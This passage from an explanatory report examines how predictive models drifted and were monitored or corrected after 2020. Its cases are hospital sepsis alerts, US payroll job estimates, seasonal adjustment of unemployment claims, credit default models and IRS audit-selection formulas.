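Wong, Cao and colleagues did not measure the model's accuracy, and their numbers are consistent with no loss of accuracy. Suppose one alert in ten was correct both before and after the virus arrived. False alarms across the 24 hospitals would have risen 43%, from about 858 a day to about 1,227. That increase could justify pausing the alerts even without a loss of accuracy, since it came at a time when, according to the paper, more than a quarter of hospitalised COVID-19 patients needed intensive care or died.

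To find out whether accuracy fell, reviewers would have to use records from spring 2020 to decide which patients had sepsis, then compare the results with 2019. The answer would depend on how they defined sepsis. If only bacterial sepsis counts, the share of correct alerts probably fell, because so many feverish patients had a virus instead. If sepsis caused by COVID-19 also counts, the share may have stayed the same or risen, because the patients who remained in hospital were sicker.

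Even a correct alert could have led to the wrong response. Wong, Cao and colleagues point out that hospitals designed many of their responses to sepsis alerts for bacterial infections. Antibiotics don't kill viruses, so the usual steps might have done little good for a patient with viral sepsis. The evidence shows that alerts surged and that Michigan's nurses found the volume unmanageable. The claim that the model became less accurate is plausible, but the letter is the only source for it.

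### When treatment makes a correct alert look false

An alert's accuracy is particularly hard to measure when staff act on it and prevent the illness it predicted. Suppose a model flags 100 patients, 40 of whom would develop septic shock without extra treatment. Staff treat all 100 and prevent 20 of the 40 cases. The hospital's records then show 20 correct alerts and 80 false ones, even though 40 were correct. Preventing more cases would make the model look even less accurate. If staff stopped trusting the alerts and ignored them, the model's measured accuracy would rise again.

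Some evidence suggests that sepsis alerts change outcomes. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments*, a meta-analysis of 18 studies, found a 19% lower risk of death where hospitals had introduced alerts, though other improvements in care may explain part of the difference. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (Ansari, Baur and Admon, 2026) simulated how such changes affect measured accuracy. When the probability of treatment rose by 16 percentage points, the measured share of correct alerts was about 65% too low, even though the model had not changed. A hospital that believed this figure might retrain or abandon a good model.

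Sepsis records can also make a model look more accurate than it is. Wong, Currey and colleagues counted a patient as having sepsis if organ function worsened around the time that staff took a culture and started antibiotics. An alert that prompts staff to do both can therefore help create the record used to judge it correct. The researchers found no significant change in recorded sepsis rates after the four health systems they studied switched models, which suggests that the switch added little of this bias.

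The simplest remedy is to withhold the score for some patients chosen at random and see what happens to them. The review *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) describes such hold-out groups as a source of unbiased data for retraining. Ansari and colleagues object that once an alert is part of normal care, patients without it may be at greater risk. Stopping the treatment programme for everyone would also give unbiased data, but Chen, Sjoding and Wiens note in *Measuring Model Performance in the Presence of an Intervention* (2025) that a hospital might then have to furlough the team that runs it. They suggest using randomised trials of the treatment, where these exist, to measure the model's accuracy in the untreated group. Their method also uses the treated group, by estimating each person's risk without treatment and weighting the records accordingly. In their tests, this chose the better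 of two models more reliably than using the untreated group alone.

### Checking the patients who were not treated

Most hospitals have no trial to draw on. In *Monitoring machine learning-based risk prediction algorithms in the presence of performativity*, Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2024) worked out when a hospital can monitor a model using only patients who received standard care. Performativity means that a prediction changes the outcome it predicts. The model doesn't change these patients' outcomes, but most of them have low scores, and the mix of scores changes as doctors come to trust the model more. The model's overall error rate among them can therefore rise or fall even when the model has become no better or worse.

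Their solution is to compare predicted and actual rates separately at each level of predicted risk. Let Y₀ be the outcome a patient would have without extra treatment. If doctors decide whom to treat from the score alone, then for any score q,

P(Y₀ = 1 | score = q, untreated) = P(Y₀ = 1 | score = q)

Suppose 100 patients each have a predicted risk of 30% and doctors treat 70 of them. About 9 of the 30 untreated patients should have the outcome. If 15 do, the model now underestimates the risk.

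In practice, doctors also look at the patient, and they may leave the healthier ones untreated. The method still works if the effect of this choice stays constant over time. If untreated patients with a predicted risk of 30% have always had an actual rate of 20%, a rise to 30% reveals a change. The hospital can also compare patients who are alike in other ways that doctors consider, such as age.

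To tell a real change from bad luck, Feng and colleagues use a cumulative sum, or CUSUM, chart. Let yᵢ be 1 if the i-th untreated patient has the outcome and 0 otherwise, and let pᵢ be the rate that the hospital expects for that patient's score. In its simplest form, the chart plots

C(t) = max over s ≤ t of |Σ (yᵢ − pᵢ)|, summing from patient s to patient t

The positive and negative differences roughly cancel out until something changes, after which they accumulate in one direction. For example, if the expected rate is 10% and 6 of 20 patients have the outcome, the sum is 6 − 2 = 4. The formula includes every starting point s because nobody knows when the change began. To set the alarm limit, the hospital simulates outcomes without any change and finds how high C(t) would go by chance.

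Feng and colleagues tried the method on a model that predicts nausea and vomiting after an anaesthetic, using records of 2,434 patients in San Francisco. They trained the model on data from January 2018 to May 2019, froze it, and began monitoring in mid-December 2019. The alarm went off in late 2020. It could not identify the cause, because the hospital had changed how it gave anti-nausea drugs, the pandemic had changed who had surgery, and infection had affected many patients' health. The researchers had also accepted a 20% chance of a false alarm. A version they kept retraining and monitored from October 2020 set off no alarm, and its AUC rose from 0.54 to 0.59, which is not much better than guessing.

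The method works least well when doctors trust the model. In Feng and colleagues' simulations, alarms generally came later as trust increased, because fewer high-scoring patients went untreated. If doctors treat everyone who scores above a threshold, there are no untreated patients above it to check. Similarly, a court that detains every high-scoring defendant cannot learn how many would have returned to court. Ansari and colleagues add that the method detects a change but does not measure how accurate the model now is.

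They propose to estimate the missing outcomes instead. Let D be the outcome, A an alert, and CE the change in the overall outcome rate that the model causes by prompting treatment. The share of alerts that would have been correct without the model's influence is

P(D|A) − CE / P(A)

In the example of 1,000 patients, the model flagged 10% of patients, 20% of those flagged had the outcome, and the extra treatment lowered the overall rate by 2 percentage points. The method gives 0.20 + 0.02/0.10 = 0.40, which is the true figure. It also recovered the true accuracy in simulations, but a real hospital would need a good estimate of how well the treatment works. If doctors treat the sickest patients for unrecorded reasons, that estimate may be wrong, and no test can rule this out.

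### Repairs that help and repairs that harm

Hospitals can look for drift without outcome data by monitoring a model's inputs. *A global log for medical AI* (2025) describes a model that Clalit Health Services, an Israeli health provider, uses to choose chronically ill patients for follow-up by nurses. Clalit's monitoring detected a shift in the results of a blood test. Without a correction, the shift would have had little effect on most patients' predicted risk after 18 months, but it would have moved the risk of nearly 10% of patients by more than 0.1 percentage points, and of about 1% by more than one point.

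Whether a monitor detects a shift can depend on the period it examines. Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, studied 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals and a model that predicts death within two weeks. Their monitor found no shift when they compared the whole pandemic with earlier data, but it detected one in April 2020 when they used 14-day windows. Retraining the model when the monitor detected a shift worked better than retraining at fixed intervals or leaving the model unchanged. They report that it raised AUC by 0.44 over the unchanged model, which is hard to believe because AUC cannot exceed 1, so the unchanged model's AUC could have been at most 0.56.

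Models that predict how many emergency patients will need a bed can also keep ranking patients well while their calibration worsens. *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* trained a model on data from 2016 and 2017 and tested it on the next six years. The AUC averaged 0.875, slightly higher than the 0.860 in training, while the daily bed error rose from 0.04 to an average of 7.42. Some increase was inevitable because a model fits its own training data best, but performance deteriorated mainly between 2020 and 2022.

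*Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model* describes a children's emergency model that drifted later. Without retraining, its AUC fell from 0.852 in 2019 to 0.799 in 2024, and its bed error rose from 2.73 to 10.6. The mix of patients changed only modestly at first and more from January 2022, long after the first wave. Weekly retraining reduced the bed error to 1.78 in 2024, and monthly retraining did almost as well over the whole period.

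Lighter repairs such as recalibration are sometimes not enough. *Emerging algorithmic bias* followed three models for surgical patients from 2014 to 2023 and recalibrated them when their predicted levels drifted. This steadied the calibration of the models for death and pneumonia but did not restore their accuracy, while the readmission model regained both.

Retraining can also make a model worse. In Toronto, longer retraining led to overfitting and catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses what it learned from earlier cases. Adding more data from community hospitals made the model steadily worse at academic hospitals. Guan, Bates and Zhou (2025) warn in *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* that forgetting can create blind spots for rare conditions and particular groups of patients, which an average over all patients could hide.

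Retraining a model on records of successfully treated patients can also make it underestimate risk. In the earlier example, treatment lowered the measured risk of the 100 flagged patients from 40% to 20%. A model retrained on those records will give similar patients a risk of 20%. If the alert threshold is 30%, these patients will no longer trigger it, staff will stop treating them early, and their risk will return to 40%. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) offers a test of whether predictions are changing outcomes, and suggests repeating it because the answer can change over time.

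Epic replaced its sepsis model in 2022 with a version that hospitals can adjust using data from their own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues compared the two versions on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. The new version's AUC was between 0.82 and 0.92, and the old one's was between 0.65 and 0.84. With thresholds set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, 13% to 26% of the new version's alerts were correct, compared with 7% to 14% of the old one's. The new version's threshold ranged from 14 to 37 across the four systems, so no single setting would have suited them all. Even with the new version, staff would have to check 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who develops sepsis within 12 hours. In August 2025, more than 100 health care organisations were still using the original.

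## US job estimates and credit models in the pandemic economy

Every month the US Bureau of Labor Statistics estimates how many jobs the country has gained or lost. It surveys employers, then adds a forecast for jobs at firms the survey can't reach. Tax records later provide a nearly complete count of the same jobs, so the Bureau can learn how wrong its estimate was. But the count arrives months after people have used the estimate.

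### Jobs at firms the survey can't reach

According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *CES Net Birth-Death Model*, the Bureau's monthly jobs survey includes about 119,000 businesses and government agencies with 622,000 worksites. The Bureau calculates the rate of job growth at workplaces that answered both this month and last month, then applies it to last month's job total.

The survey leaves out new firms. The Bureau draws its sample from unemployment insurance tax records, and Bernal and Khan explain in *BLS Establishment Survey National Estimates Revised to Incorporate March 2024 Benchmarks* that it can't collect data from a workplace less than a year old. Closures are also hard to detect, because firms that have shut down don't answer the survey, and neither do many healthy firms.

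The Bureau's "birth-death" method deals with both problems in two steps. The first leaves workplaces that didn't answer out of the growth calculation, which amounts to assuming that they grew like the others. Jobs at closed firms therefore stay in the estimate, where they stand in for the missing jobs at new firms. The second step adds a forecast of the remaining difference:

E(t) = E(t − 1) × g(t) + N(t)

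E(t) is employment in month t, g(t) is the ratio of that month's jobs to the previous month's at workplaces that answered the survey in both months, and N(t) is the forecast. To find past values of N, the Bureau applies the first step to old tax records and calculates the difference between the result and the true total. An ARIMA model, which projects a series forward from its own past values and errors, then extends five years of these differences to the current month. In the original version, the newest data were nine months old.

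Suppose an industry has 100,000 jobs, 2,000 of them at firms that close this month. The surviving firms grow by 1%, to 98,980 jobs, and new firms hire 2,100 people, so the true total is 101,080. Applying 1% growth to all 100,000 jobs gives 101,000, so the correction, N, should be 80. A forecast of N based on ordinary years would probably be close.

Now suppose that in a pandemic, firms with 10,000 jobs between them close, the others cut a tenth of their jobs, and new firms hire only 500 people. The true total is 81,500, but the formula gives 90,000 + 80 = 90,080. The estimate is more than 8,500 jobs too high, even though the survey measured the surviving firms perfectly. The first step wrongly assumed that new firms would roughly replace the closed ones, and the second wrongly assumed that this year's difference would resemble those of the past five years.

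### What the Bureau changed in 2020

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *CES Birth-Death Model Frequently Asked Questions* describes how the Bureau altered both steps for estimates from March 2020 to September 2021. Some employers answered the survey but reported that they had no workers left. The Bureau normally excludes these reports from the growth rate, but during this period it counted the excess over an ordinary month's number as real job losses. From May 2020, it also counted the excess of employers returning from zero as real job gains. It also added each month's survey growth to the forecasting model, so that N(t) could respond to current conditions.

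Staff could act so quickly partly because they had studied similar changes after the recession of 2008–09. Ryan Decker, an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, reviews the method's history in *Measuring Payroll Employment* (2026). Decker reports that the changes, along with others made at the time, significantly reduced the overall error, although errors grew in some industries.

The Bureau then went back to the old forecast, but the relationship between new and closing firms had not returned to its old pattern. In February 2025, the Bureau acknowledged that its birth-death forecasts had shown persistent and relatively large errors since the 2020 benchmark.

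### What the tax records revealed

Nearly all US employers must report their employment and wages to a state agency four times a year. These reports cover about 97% of the jobs the survey is meant to measure, and the Bureau fills in the rest from other sources. Once a year, it replaces its estimate for March with this count, a step it calls benchmarking. The difference between the count and the estimate is the benchmark revision, which is negative when the estimate was too high.

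| Estimate for | Preliminary revision | Final revision | Part due to the birth-death forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | −818,000 (August 2024) | −598,000 (February 2025) | Forecast 256,000 too high |
| March 2025 | −911,000 (September 2025) | −862,000 (February 2026) | 14% of the private-sector revision |
| March 2026 | −79,000 (August 2026) | Due February 2027 | Not yet published |

The March 2024 figures come from the Congressional Research Service's *Current Employment Survey Benchmark Revisions* (2025) and from Bernal and Khan. The 2025 figures come from Decker and two Bureau of Labor Statistics publications, *Current Employment Statistics Preliminary Benchmark (National)* (2025) and *CES Benchmark Announcement* (2026). The 2026 figures come from the Bureau's *Current Employment Statistics Preliminary Benchmark (National)* (2026).

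Errors accumulate because each month's estimate starts from the last one. The error in the March 2024 figure began building up in April 2023. The public learned its approximate size 16 months later, and the Bureau corrected its official figures after 22 months. The first announcement put the number of jobs 220,000 too low. Tax records can also contain errors and be revised, so an agency that waits for better data gets a more accurate answer, but later.

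Benchmarking shows how large the error was by March, but not when it arose. The Bureau assumes the error grew at a steady rate, so it spreads the correction evenly over the preceding 11 months. Decker quotes a Bureau researcher who wrote that this assumption is "almost certainly wrong".

People mostly use these figures to judge whether the economy is adding jobs, and for that purpose a revision of half a percent is large. An error of 862,000 over a year is about 72,000 jobs a month. The February 2026 revisions cut estimated average monthly job growth in 2025 from roughly 50,000 to 15,000, according to the Washington Examiner's *Payroll jobs number revised down by over a million for 2025*. A total can also be nearly right because errors in different sectors cancel out. The total revision for March 2021 was only −7,000, but Bernal and Khan list a downward revision of 572,000 for leisure and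 hospitality, which includes restaurants and hotels, and upward revisions of 307,000 for trade, transport and utilities and 249,000 for government.

### How much of the error came from the model

Errors in the birth-death forecast explain less than half of either recent large revision. For the year to March 2024, the Bureau forecast a net gain of 1,365,000 jobs from business births and deaths, and the tax records showed 1,109,000. The difference of 256,000 equals about 43% of the total revision. The forecast is still an obvious place to look for errors, partly because it accounted for more than 70% of the private-sector job growth that the Bureau published, before benchmarking, for the year to March 2025.

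Decker calculates the model's share differently, counting only private employers and measuring against forecasts that the Bureau had already updated once. The forecast accounted for an average of 82% of the large revisions of 2009, 2010 and 2012, but only 34% of those of 2022, 2024 and 2025. In 2025 its share was 14%, or about 120,000 jobs.

That share is low partly because the Bureau had adjusted the forecasts. In February 2025 it again included current survey growth in them, this time only for April to October 2024, which lowered them by 228,000 jobs compared with the usual method. The tax records later showed that this had reduced the 2025 revision by about 200,000 jobs. Without the adjustment, the revision would have been more than a million jobs, and the forecasts would have accounted for about 30% of it.

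Most of the 2025 error came from the survey. The Bureau's early research pointed to two causes, neither of which a new forecasting model would fix. Some businesses reported more workers to the survey than to the tax authorities, and businesses that did not answer the survey reported less employment in their tax records than those that did. Decker shows that the share of sampled businesses taking part is falling, which makes the second problem more serious.

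The recent revisions also don't prove that the job estimates have become fundamentally worse. Pinheiro and Quinlan (2026), in *BLS Benchmark Revisions*, tested revisions to monthly job growth from 1965 to 2025 and found no structural break, meaning no point at which the pattern clearly changed. The 2025 revision was just outside the plus or minus 0.5% range the Bureau has treated as normal. The paper did find that past revisions help predict later ones, as Google's past flu errors did, although the link between revisions has weakened.

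The Bureau could use its tax records more often, since they arrive every quarter. Its researchers developed a method of quarterly benchmarking that seemed to improve accuracy, but in 2021 the Bureau stopped the work, citing critical problems with all the methods it had tried. Decker suggests instead that a model use the gap between the survey and the latest tax records to adjust the estimates without replacing them.

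Since January 2026, the Bureau has included current survey growth in its first estimate each month. The small preliminary revision for March 2026 is encouraging, but the Bureau hasn't yet separated error in the forecast from error in the survey. The total revision is also small partly because an upward revision in government jobs offset some of the −178,000 revision for private employers.

Publishing corrections can be risky for an agency. President Trump fired the head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics in August 2025 after a jobs report lowered the previous months' figures. Those monthly revisions were routine and mostly reflect late survey answers and new seasonal factors, but the firing gives other officials a reason to make fewer corrections.

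### Removing a season that hadn't grown

State offices count the claims for unemployment insurance each week, so the raw number needs no forecast. But claims rise and fall with holidays, weather and the school year, so a rise in early January may have little to do with the economy. Statisticians therefore publish a second series with the usual seasonal pattern removed.

Before the pandemic, the US government seasonally adjusted weekly unemployment claims by dividing them by a seasonal factor. Suppose claims in a certain week are normally 20% above the underlying level, so the factor is 1.2. If 240,000 people apply, the adjusted figure is 240,000 / 1.2 = 200,000, which removes 40,000 seasonal claims. Now suppose a pandemic closes much of the economy and 2.4 million people apply in the same week of the next year. Dividing by 1.2 gives 2 million and removes 400,000 claims, even though the number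 of people who lose seasonal jobs that week hasn't grown. An additive adjustment would subtract the usual 40,000 and give 2.36 million.

In weeks when claims are normally low, the same method adds too many claims. In late March 2020, it raised the actual count of 6.016 million by 851,000, to 6.867 million. The average adjustment in 2019 was 31,000, according to *How Statistical Methods Have Destroyed 3.7 Million Jobs*, by the investment adviser NISA.

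Dividing claims by a seasonal factor could reverse the direction of a change, because the factor differs from week to week. If claims fall from 1.5 million to 1.4 million while the factor falls from 1.2 to 1.0, the adjusted figure rises from 1.25 million to 1.4 million. In July 2020, many news outlets reported the first rise in claims in 15 weeks, although the actual number had fallen (Axios, 2020). NISA found that over three weeks that month, actual claims fell by 306,000 while adjusted claims rose by 126,000.

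On 27 August 2020, more than five months after unemployment claims surged, the Department of Labor's *Revision to Seasonal Adjustment Factors* (2020) announced that additive factors would replace multiplicative ones from the 3 September release. The Bureau of Labor Statistics, which calculates the factors for the department, had recommended the change. The bureau's *The Challenges of Seasonal Adjustment during the COVID-19 Pandemic* explains that multiplicative factors can adjust too much or too little when a series suddenly jumps to a new level.

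The Labor Department applied its new seasonal adjustment method to the latest week without revising earlier weeks, so seasonally adjusted unemployment claims appeared to fall from 1.011 million to 881,000. Haver Analytics' *New Seasonal Adjustment Complicates U.S. State Claims Data* calculated that claims had risen slightly when both weeks were adjusted the same way. Marketplace (2020) advised its audience to follow the total number of people receiving benefits instead.

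The Bureau later applied the additive method to the whole period from the week ending 21 March 2020 to the week ending 19 June 2021. It uses multiplicative factors before and after those dates because statistical tests favour them in normal times, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Seasonal Adjustment for Weekly Unemployment Insurance Claims*. The old method was therefore sound, but it had been used outside the range of claims for which statisticians had tested it.

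Automatic updating would not necessarily have prevented the problem. The Bureau recalculates the seasonal factors for its job estimates every month from the latest data, and this kind of updating can absorb a shock into the seasonal pattern. If the model had treated the April 2020 collapse in employment as seasonal, its adjusted estimates would have understated a real collapse in a later April. Staff prevented this by marking pandemic months as outliers, which excluded them from the software's estimate of the seasonal pattern.

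Anyone could have noticed the problem with the claims figures without waiting for tax records, because the department published the actual count beside the adjusted one. The adjustment was 851,000 when 31,000 was typical, a difference large enough to see without a statistical test.

### Credit models when borrowers could stop paying

Lenders use models to predict which borrowers will default. Most lenders are private companies, but government policy in 2020 weakened the link between job loss and default on which their models depended. In earlier recessions, people who lost their jobs often missed payments and later defaulted. In 2020, governments replaced much of the lost income. The US government sent most adults cheques of up to $1,200 and added $600 a week to unemployment benefits. Lenders also let millions of borrowers postpone their payments. As a result, an unemployed borrower was less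 likely to default than one with the same credit record in an earlier recession, a change known as concept drift.

Suppose that in a normal year 20% of borrowers who lose their jobs default, compared with 2% of everyone else. If 4% of borrowers are out of work, the overall default rate is 2.7%. If unemployment among borrowers rises to 14%, a model fitted to normal years predicts a default rate of 4.5%. But if cheques and payment holidays cut the two rates to 5% and 1.5%, only 2.0% of borrowers default, which is lower than in a normal year.

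Payment holidays also changed the data. The CARES Act of March 2020 generally required US lenders that let a borrower postpone payments to keep reporting the account as up to date if it had been up to date before. Someone who had stopped paying because they lost their job could then have the same credit file as someone who had paid every month. Models that relied on unemployment were likely to overestimate defaults while the support lasted, and models that relied on payment history could underestimate them once it ended. A model retrained on 2020 data might have given job loss almost no weight in predicting default.

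In an August 2020 Bank of England survey, reported in *The impact of Covid on machine learning and data science in UK banking*, about 35% of banks said the pandemic had harmed the performance of their machine-learning models. The Bank thought this was probably because unemployment and mortgage payment holidays had changed greatly, so the models needed recalibrating. The true share may have been higher, because payment holidays had postponed many of the defaults that would have exposed errors.

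Lenders responded by using their own judgement to raise or lower their models' estimates of future losses. Accountants call these changes overlays or post-model adjustments. Some lenders lowered estimates that had risen sharply with unemployment, because the models had no data on government support of this size. Others raised theirs to cover the defaults they expected when that support ended.

For the first year or so, the managers who had lowered the estimates appeared to be right. Federal Reserve figures show that the share of US credit card debt at least 30 days overdue fell from more than 2.5% at the start of 2020 to about 1.6% in mid-2021, although unemployment had reached its highest level since the Great Depression. Banks that had set aside money for a wave of defaults released much of it in 2021. The overdue share then rose to more than 3% by early 2024. By then, high inflation and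 higher interest rates were also affecting borrowers, so the increase doesn't prove that the managers who expected delayed defaults had been right.

### When an override helps

Managers who lowered loss estimates in 2020 knew about the cheques and the payment holidays, which models fitted to earlier recessions did not include. An override is most likely to improve a model when, as here, a person knows a relevant fact that is missing from the model's data. Predicting when the support would stop mattering was much harder, because the managers had no similar episode to learn from either. Their judgement on that question was also a forecast, based on less data than the model's.

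A manager overriding a credit model may know that payment holidays reduce defaults but not know whether to cut the model's estimate by a tenth or by half. In 2020, by contrast, the Bureau of Labor Statistics could measure how many more employers than usual were reporting no workers, so it could calculate its correction from data and repeat the calculation every month.

An agency can tell whether overriding a model improved an estimate only if it keeps the model's original output. The Bureau published its forecasts for April to October 2024 both with and without the adjustment, and a year later tax records showed which were closer. A lender that records only its final loss estimate can't tell whether a good result came from the model or from managers' adjustments.

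Knowing when to stop an adjustment is also difficult. The additive adjustment of claims became unnecessary once claims had come down, and keeping it would have made later figures worse. The Bureau dropped the birth-death forecast's link to current survey growth in 2021, restored it for part of 2024 and made it permanent in 2026. In early 2025 it had said the monthly schedule didn't leave enough time for the extra processing, so for a year it knew of a better method that it couldn't use for its first estimates.

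The old forecast used no current survey data, so an error in this month's survey could not affect it. In the permanent version, the survey's growth rate affects the estimate twice, once directly and once through the forecast. Decker warns that this might exaggerate random monthly noise. It could also magnify a lasting bias. If struggling businesses stop answering the survey, measured growth will be too high, and the forecast for new and closed firms will probably rise with it.

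## US tax audit selection and the shrinking of random audits

The Bureau of Labor Statistics can check its job estimates against tax records that employers must file anyway. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), which collects US federal taxes, has no similar record of how much tax each person should have paid. It has to audit people to find out, and if it audits only the returns its models flag, it learns nothing about the rest. Since the 1960s, with one long gap, the IRS has also audited some returns chosen at random. These random audits are the ground truth for its main scoring formulas. The IRS selected about a tenth as many returns for random audits for tax year 2021 as for 2015.

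### How a return gets its score

The IRS scores individual returns with a set of formulas called the Discriminant Function, or DIF. *Improvements in Return Scoring and Resource Allocation at the Strategic Level* (2019), a report by the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration, which oversees the IRS, explains the process. The IRS first sorts returns into classes, mainly by income or assets. Within each class, a formula combines the entries on a return, and the ratios between them, into a single score. A higher score means an audit is more likely to change the tax owed significantly. The score doesn't show which entry is suspicious or account for the cost of the audit.

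Experienced examiners then read the highest-scoring returns, drop those that don't seem worth auditing, and pass the rest to auditors. The IRS says the returns it audits this way come from the top 2% to 3% of scores.

The IRS builds its DIF formulas only from random audits, in which every return has a chance of selection, whatever its score. A new formula fitted to audits that the old formula had selected would miss the same kinds of noncompliance, because those audits would include almost no returns that the old formula had scored as low risk.

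The sample is random within groups. The IRS divides taxpayers by income, self-employment and similar facts, and audits a larger share of some groups than of others. To estimate a national error rate, it has to weight each group by its true size:

national error rate = Σ (N_g / N) × e_g

N_g is the number of returns in group g, N is the total number of returns, and e_g is the share of audited returns in the group that contain an error. If 10% of taxpayers are self-employed and 60% of their returns contain errors, compared with 30% of other returns, the national rate is 0.1 × 60% + 0.9 × 30% = 33%. The result is still 33% if half of the audits are of self-employed people.

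### Thirteen years of scores from 1988 returns

The first random audits, under the Taxpayer Compliance Measurement Program, checked every line of each chosen return. The IRS thought these audits cost too much, intruded on honest taxpayers and produced data too late, according to *Tax Administration* (1993), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. The IRS planned to scale them back, and GAO warned that less accurate formulas could lead the IRS to audit more people who had done nothing wrong.

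The IRS had run these surveys every three years, most recently for tax year 1988. Bennett's *Preliminary Results of the National Research Program's Reporting Compliance Study* reports that the IRS tried three times in the 1990s to run another and failed each time to win enough support, including from Congress. GAO's *Tax Administration* (2002) describes the survey planned for 1994, which would have covered more than 150,000 returns, 92,000 of them from individuals. The IRS cancelled it before the audits began, because of its cost and because Congress, the media and taxpayers objected to the burden.

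Bennett, who worked at the IRS, counts 14 years in which the agency relied on the 1988 data. From January 1993 until the end of 2005, the IRS scored returns with formulas fitted to those data. The returns were for tax years 1992 to 2004, so the data were four years older than the first returns and 16 years older than the last.

### What the gap did to audits

The best evidence of damage is the no-change rate, the share of audits that end with no change to the tax owed. GAO's 2002 report gives four figures for this rate.

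| Returns | No-change rate |
|---|---|
| Year before the IRS first used formulas (1960s) | 46% |
| Filed in 1994 | 19% |
| 1998 returns | 24% |
| Filed in 2005 (IRS projection) | 27% |

GAO attributes the rise after 1994 to the ageing formulas. Its *Tax Administration* (2003) adds that a "large and growing number" of audits were of compliant taxpayers. If the projection was right, the formulas had lost 8 of the 27 percentage points they had once gained over the old method, but were still much better than no formula.

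This was probably silent degradation, but the figures don't separate the effect of old data from other causes. A no-change rate also depends on how far down the ranking the IRS goes and how thorough its auditors are. GAO's *Tax Administration* (1999) warned that the rate gives an incomplete picture of how well audits work. It found that the IRS had used the DIF to choose 59% of 1.1 million audits of returns received from 1992 to 1994, and that audits chosen in other ways generally had lower no-change rates. If those other methods improve, they can take more of the best cases, which raises the no-change rate of DIF audits even if the formula is as accurate as before.

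The no-change rate also gives no information about evaders whom the IRS didn't audit. The IRS needed a new random sample to learn about them, and it finally drew one from tax year 2001 returns under its new National Research Program. Bennett's comparison shows that the share of owed tax that people correctly reported had barely changed nationally, from 93.2% in 1988 to 92.4% in 2001, counting only errors that auditors could detect.

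The kinds of error had changed more. In 1988 auditors most often corrected interest income (15.5 million corrections nationally), followed by cash gifts to charity (11.1 million). By 2001 cash gifts were first, with 17 million, and interest had fallen to 13.6 million. In both years the largest error in dollars was sole proprietors' unreported sales. A formula from 1988 would therefore still have been useful in 2001, but it was based on a different mix of errors.

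Even the small fall in the national average is uncertain, because the IRS had changed its audit method. To reduce the burden on taxpayers, examiners first checked each return against bank reports, employers' reports and property records, and usually questioned only what they couldn't confirm. The IRS also planned line-by-line audits of 1,683 returns to compare the two methods. Preliminary results suggested the new method found more errors than the old one, by slightly over two percentage points. Bennett could not explain this and provisionally assumed the methods were equivalent. But if the difference was real, compliance may have improved since 1988.

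The old data also led the planners of the new survey to underestimate how many returns would need an interview. They expected to accept about 8,000 of 49,000 returns without contacting the taxpayer and to settle another 9,000 by post. They actually accepted about 2,900 of 46,000 and chose 1,800 for audit by post, while 41,000 needed an interview. GAO partly blames the 1988 data. Bennett also mentions the number of complex returns in the final sample and overoptimism about what auditors could settle by post.

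### Testing the scores

Formulas based on the 2001 sample began scoring returns in January 2006, and the IRS has updated them using later random audits. TIGTA tested the formulas on about 41,000 audits of returns filed in 2015. It divided each of 11 classes of returns into 20 equal groups by score and calculated the average extra tax per audit in each group. In nine classes, the highest-scoring group did not have the highest average. This was still true in seven after TIGTA capped extreme amounts, as the IRS had suggested.

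A class can fail the test even when its highest-scoring group has a much larger capped average than its lowest-scoring group. In one class that failed, the average rose from $3,425 in the lowest-scoring group to $6,814 in the highest, but another group reached $7,097. In a different class, the average rose only from $2,641 to $2,933, which is better evidence of a weak formula. The IRS rejected TIGTA's recommendation to look for improvements and replied that it had already updated the formulas for ten of the 11 classes.

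The IRS also objected that all of these returns had very high scores. Comparing them with each other can't show whether the formula separates them from the other 97% or so. The IRS wanted to use its random audits for that comparison, but TIGTA pointed out that the IRS had built the formulas from random audits. A fair test would apply the formula to a new random sample that wasn't used to build it, so the IRS needs random audits to check its formulas as well as to build them.

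Random audits also miss some errors. GAO's *Tax Gap* (2024) reports that for tax years 2014 to 2016, auditors' findings implied that individuals underreported $145 billion of tax a year. The IRS raised this estimate to $278 billion to adjust for differences in how much individual auditors detect. The adjustment added 171% to the estimate for business income but only 11% to the estimate for tax credits. Random audits therefore measure errors in credit claims much more accurately than errors in business profits, and a formula fitted to their results may end up selecting for the business errors that auditors are good at spotting.

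### The system for refundable credits

A refundable credit is a tax credit that the government pays out even if it exceeds the tax someone owes. The Earned Income Tax Credit, for people with low earnings, leads to more audits than any other refundable credit. The IRS audits these claims by mail, usually before it pays the refund, and freezes the credit until the audit ends.

GAO's *Tax Enforcement* (2024) describes how one IRS division chooses most of the returns it audits. A system called the Dependent Database applies rules to each return, such as whether two people have claimed the same child. The system also compares the return with outside records of child custody and parentage. A separate model then scores the returns that break a rule, using patterns in past audits. The IRS ranks these returns by score and automatically audits from the top until it has filled its quota. In fiscal year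 2022, this system chose 264,577 of the division's 326,850 audits, or 81%.

GAO found that some of the system's risk scores differed by sex and had not changed since 2001, the year the IRS last documented the validity of its rules. Officials answered that most rules test legal conditions, such as whether a child lived with the claimant, and that they had regularly evaluated the rules' performance. This is a fair defence of a rule against claiming the same child twice, which stays valid unless the law changes, but a poor one for a risk score that varies by sex, because the link between a parent's sex and the chance of a wrong claim can change as families do. The evidence shows that the IRS neglected these scores, but GAO didn't measure whether they had become less accurate.

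The outside records changed while the rules stayed the same. One database, Kidlink, generally covers only children born after 1998, so in 2001 the IRS could have used it to confirm the parents of toddlers but not of teenagers. By 2015 it covered most children whom a taxpayer might claim. The IRS concluded in 2011 that the custody database was not reliable enough to justify denying a claim without an audit, but kept using it to choose whom to audit.

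The scoring model dated from 2009 and had a design flaw unrelated to its age. It combined 44 rules, each with a confidence value, in a way that could give a return a lower score for breaking an additional rule. Averaging, for example, would give 0.9 to a return that broke only a rule with a confidence of 0.9, but 0.7 to one that also broke a rule with a confidence of 0.5. The IRS replaced the model in 2024.

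### Audits that nobody answers

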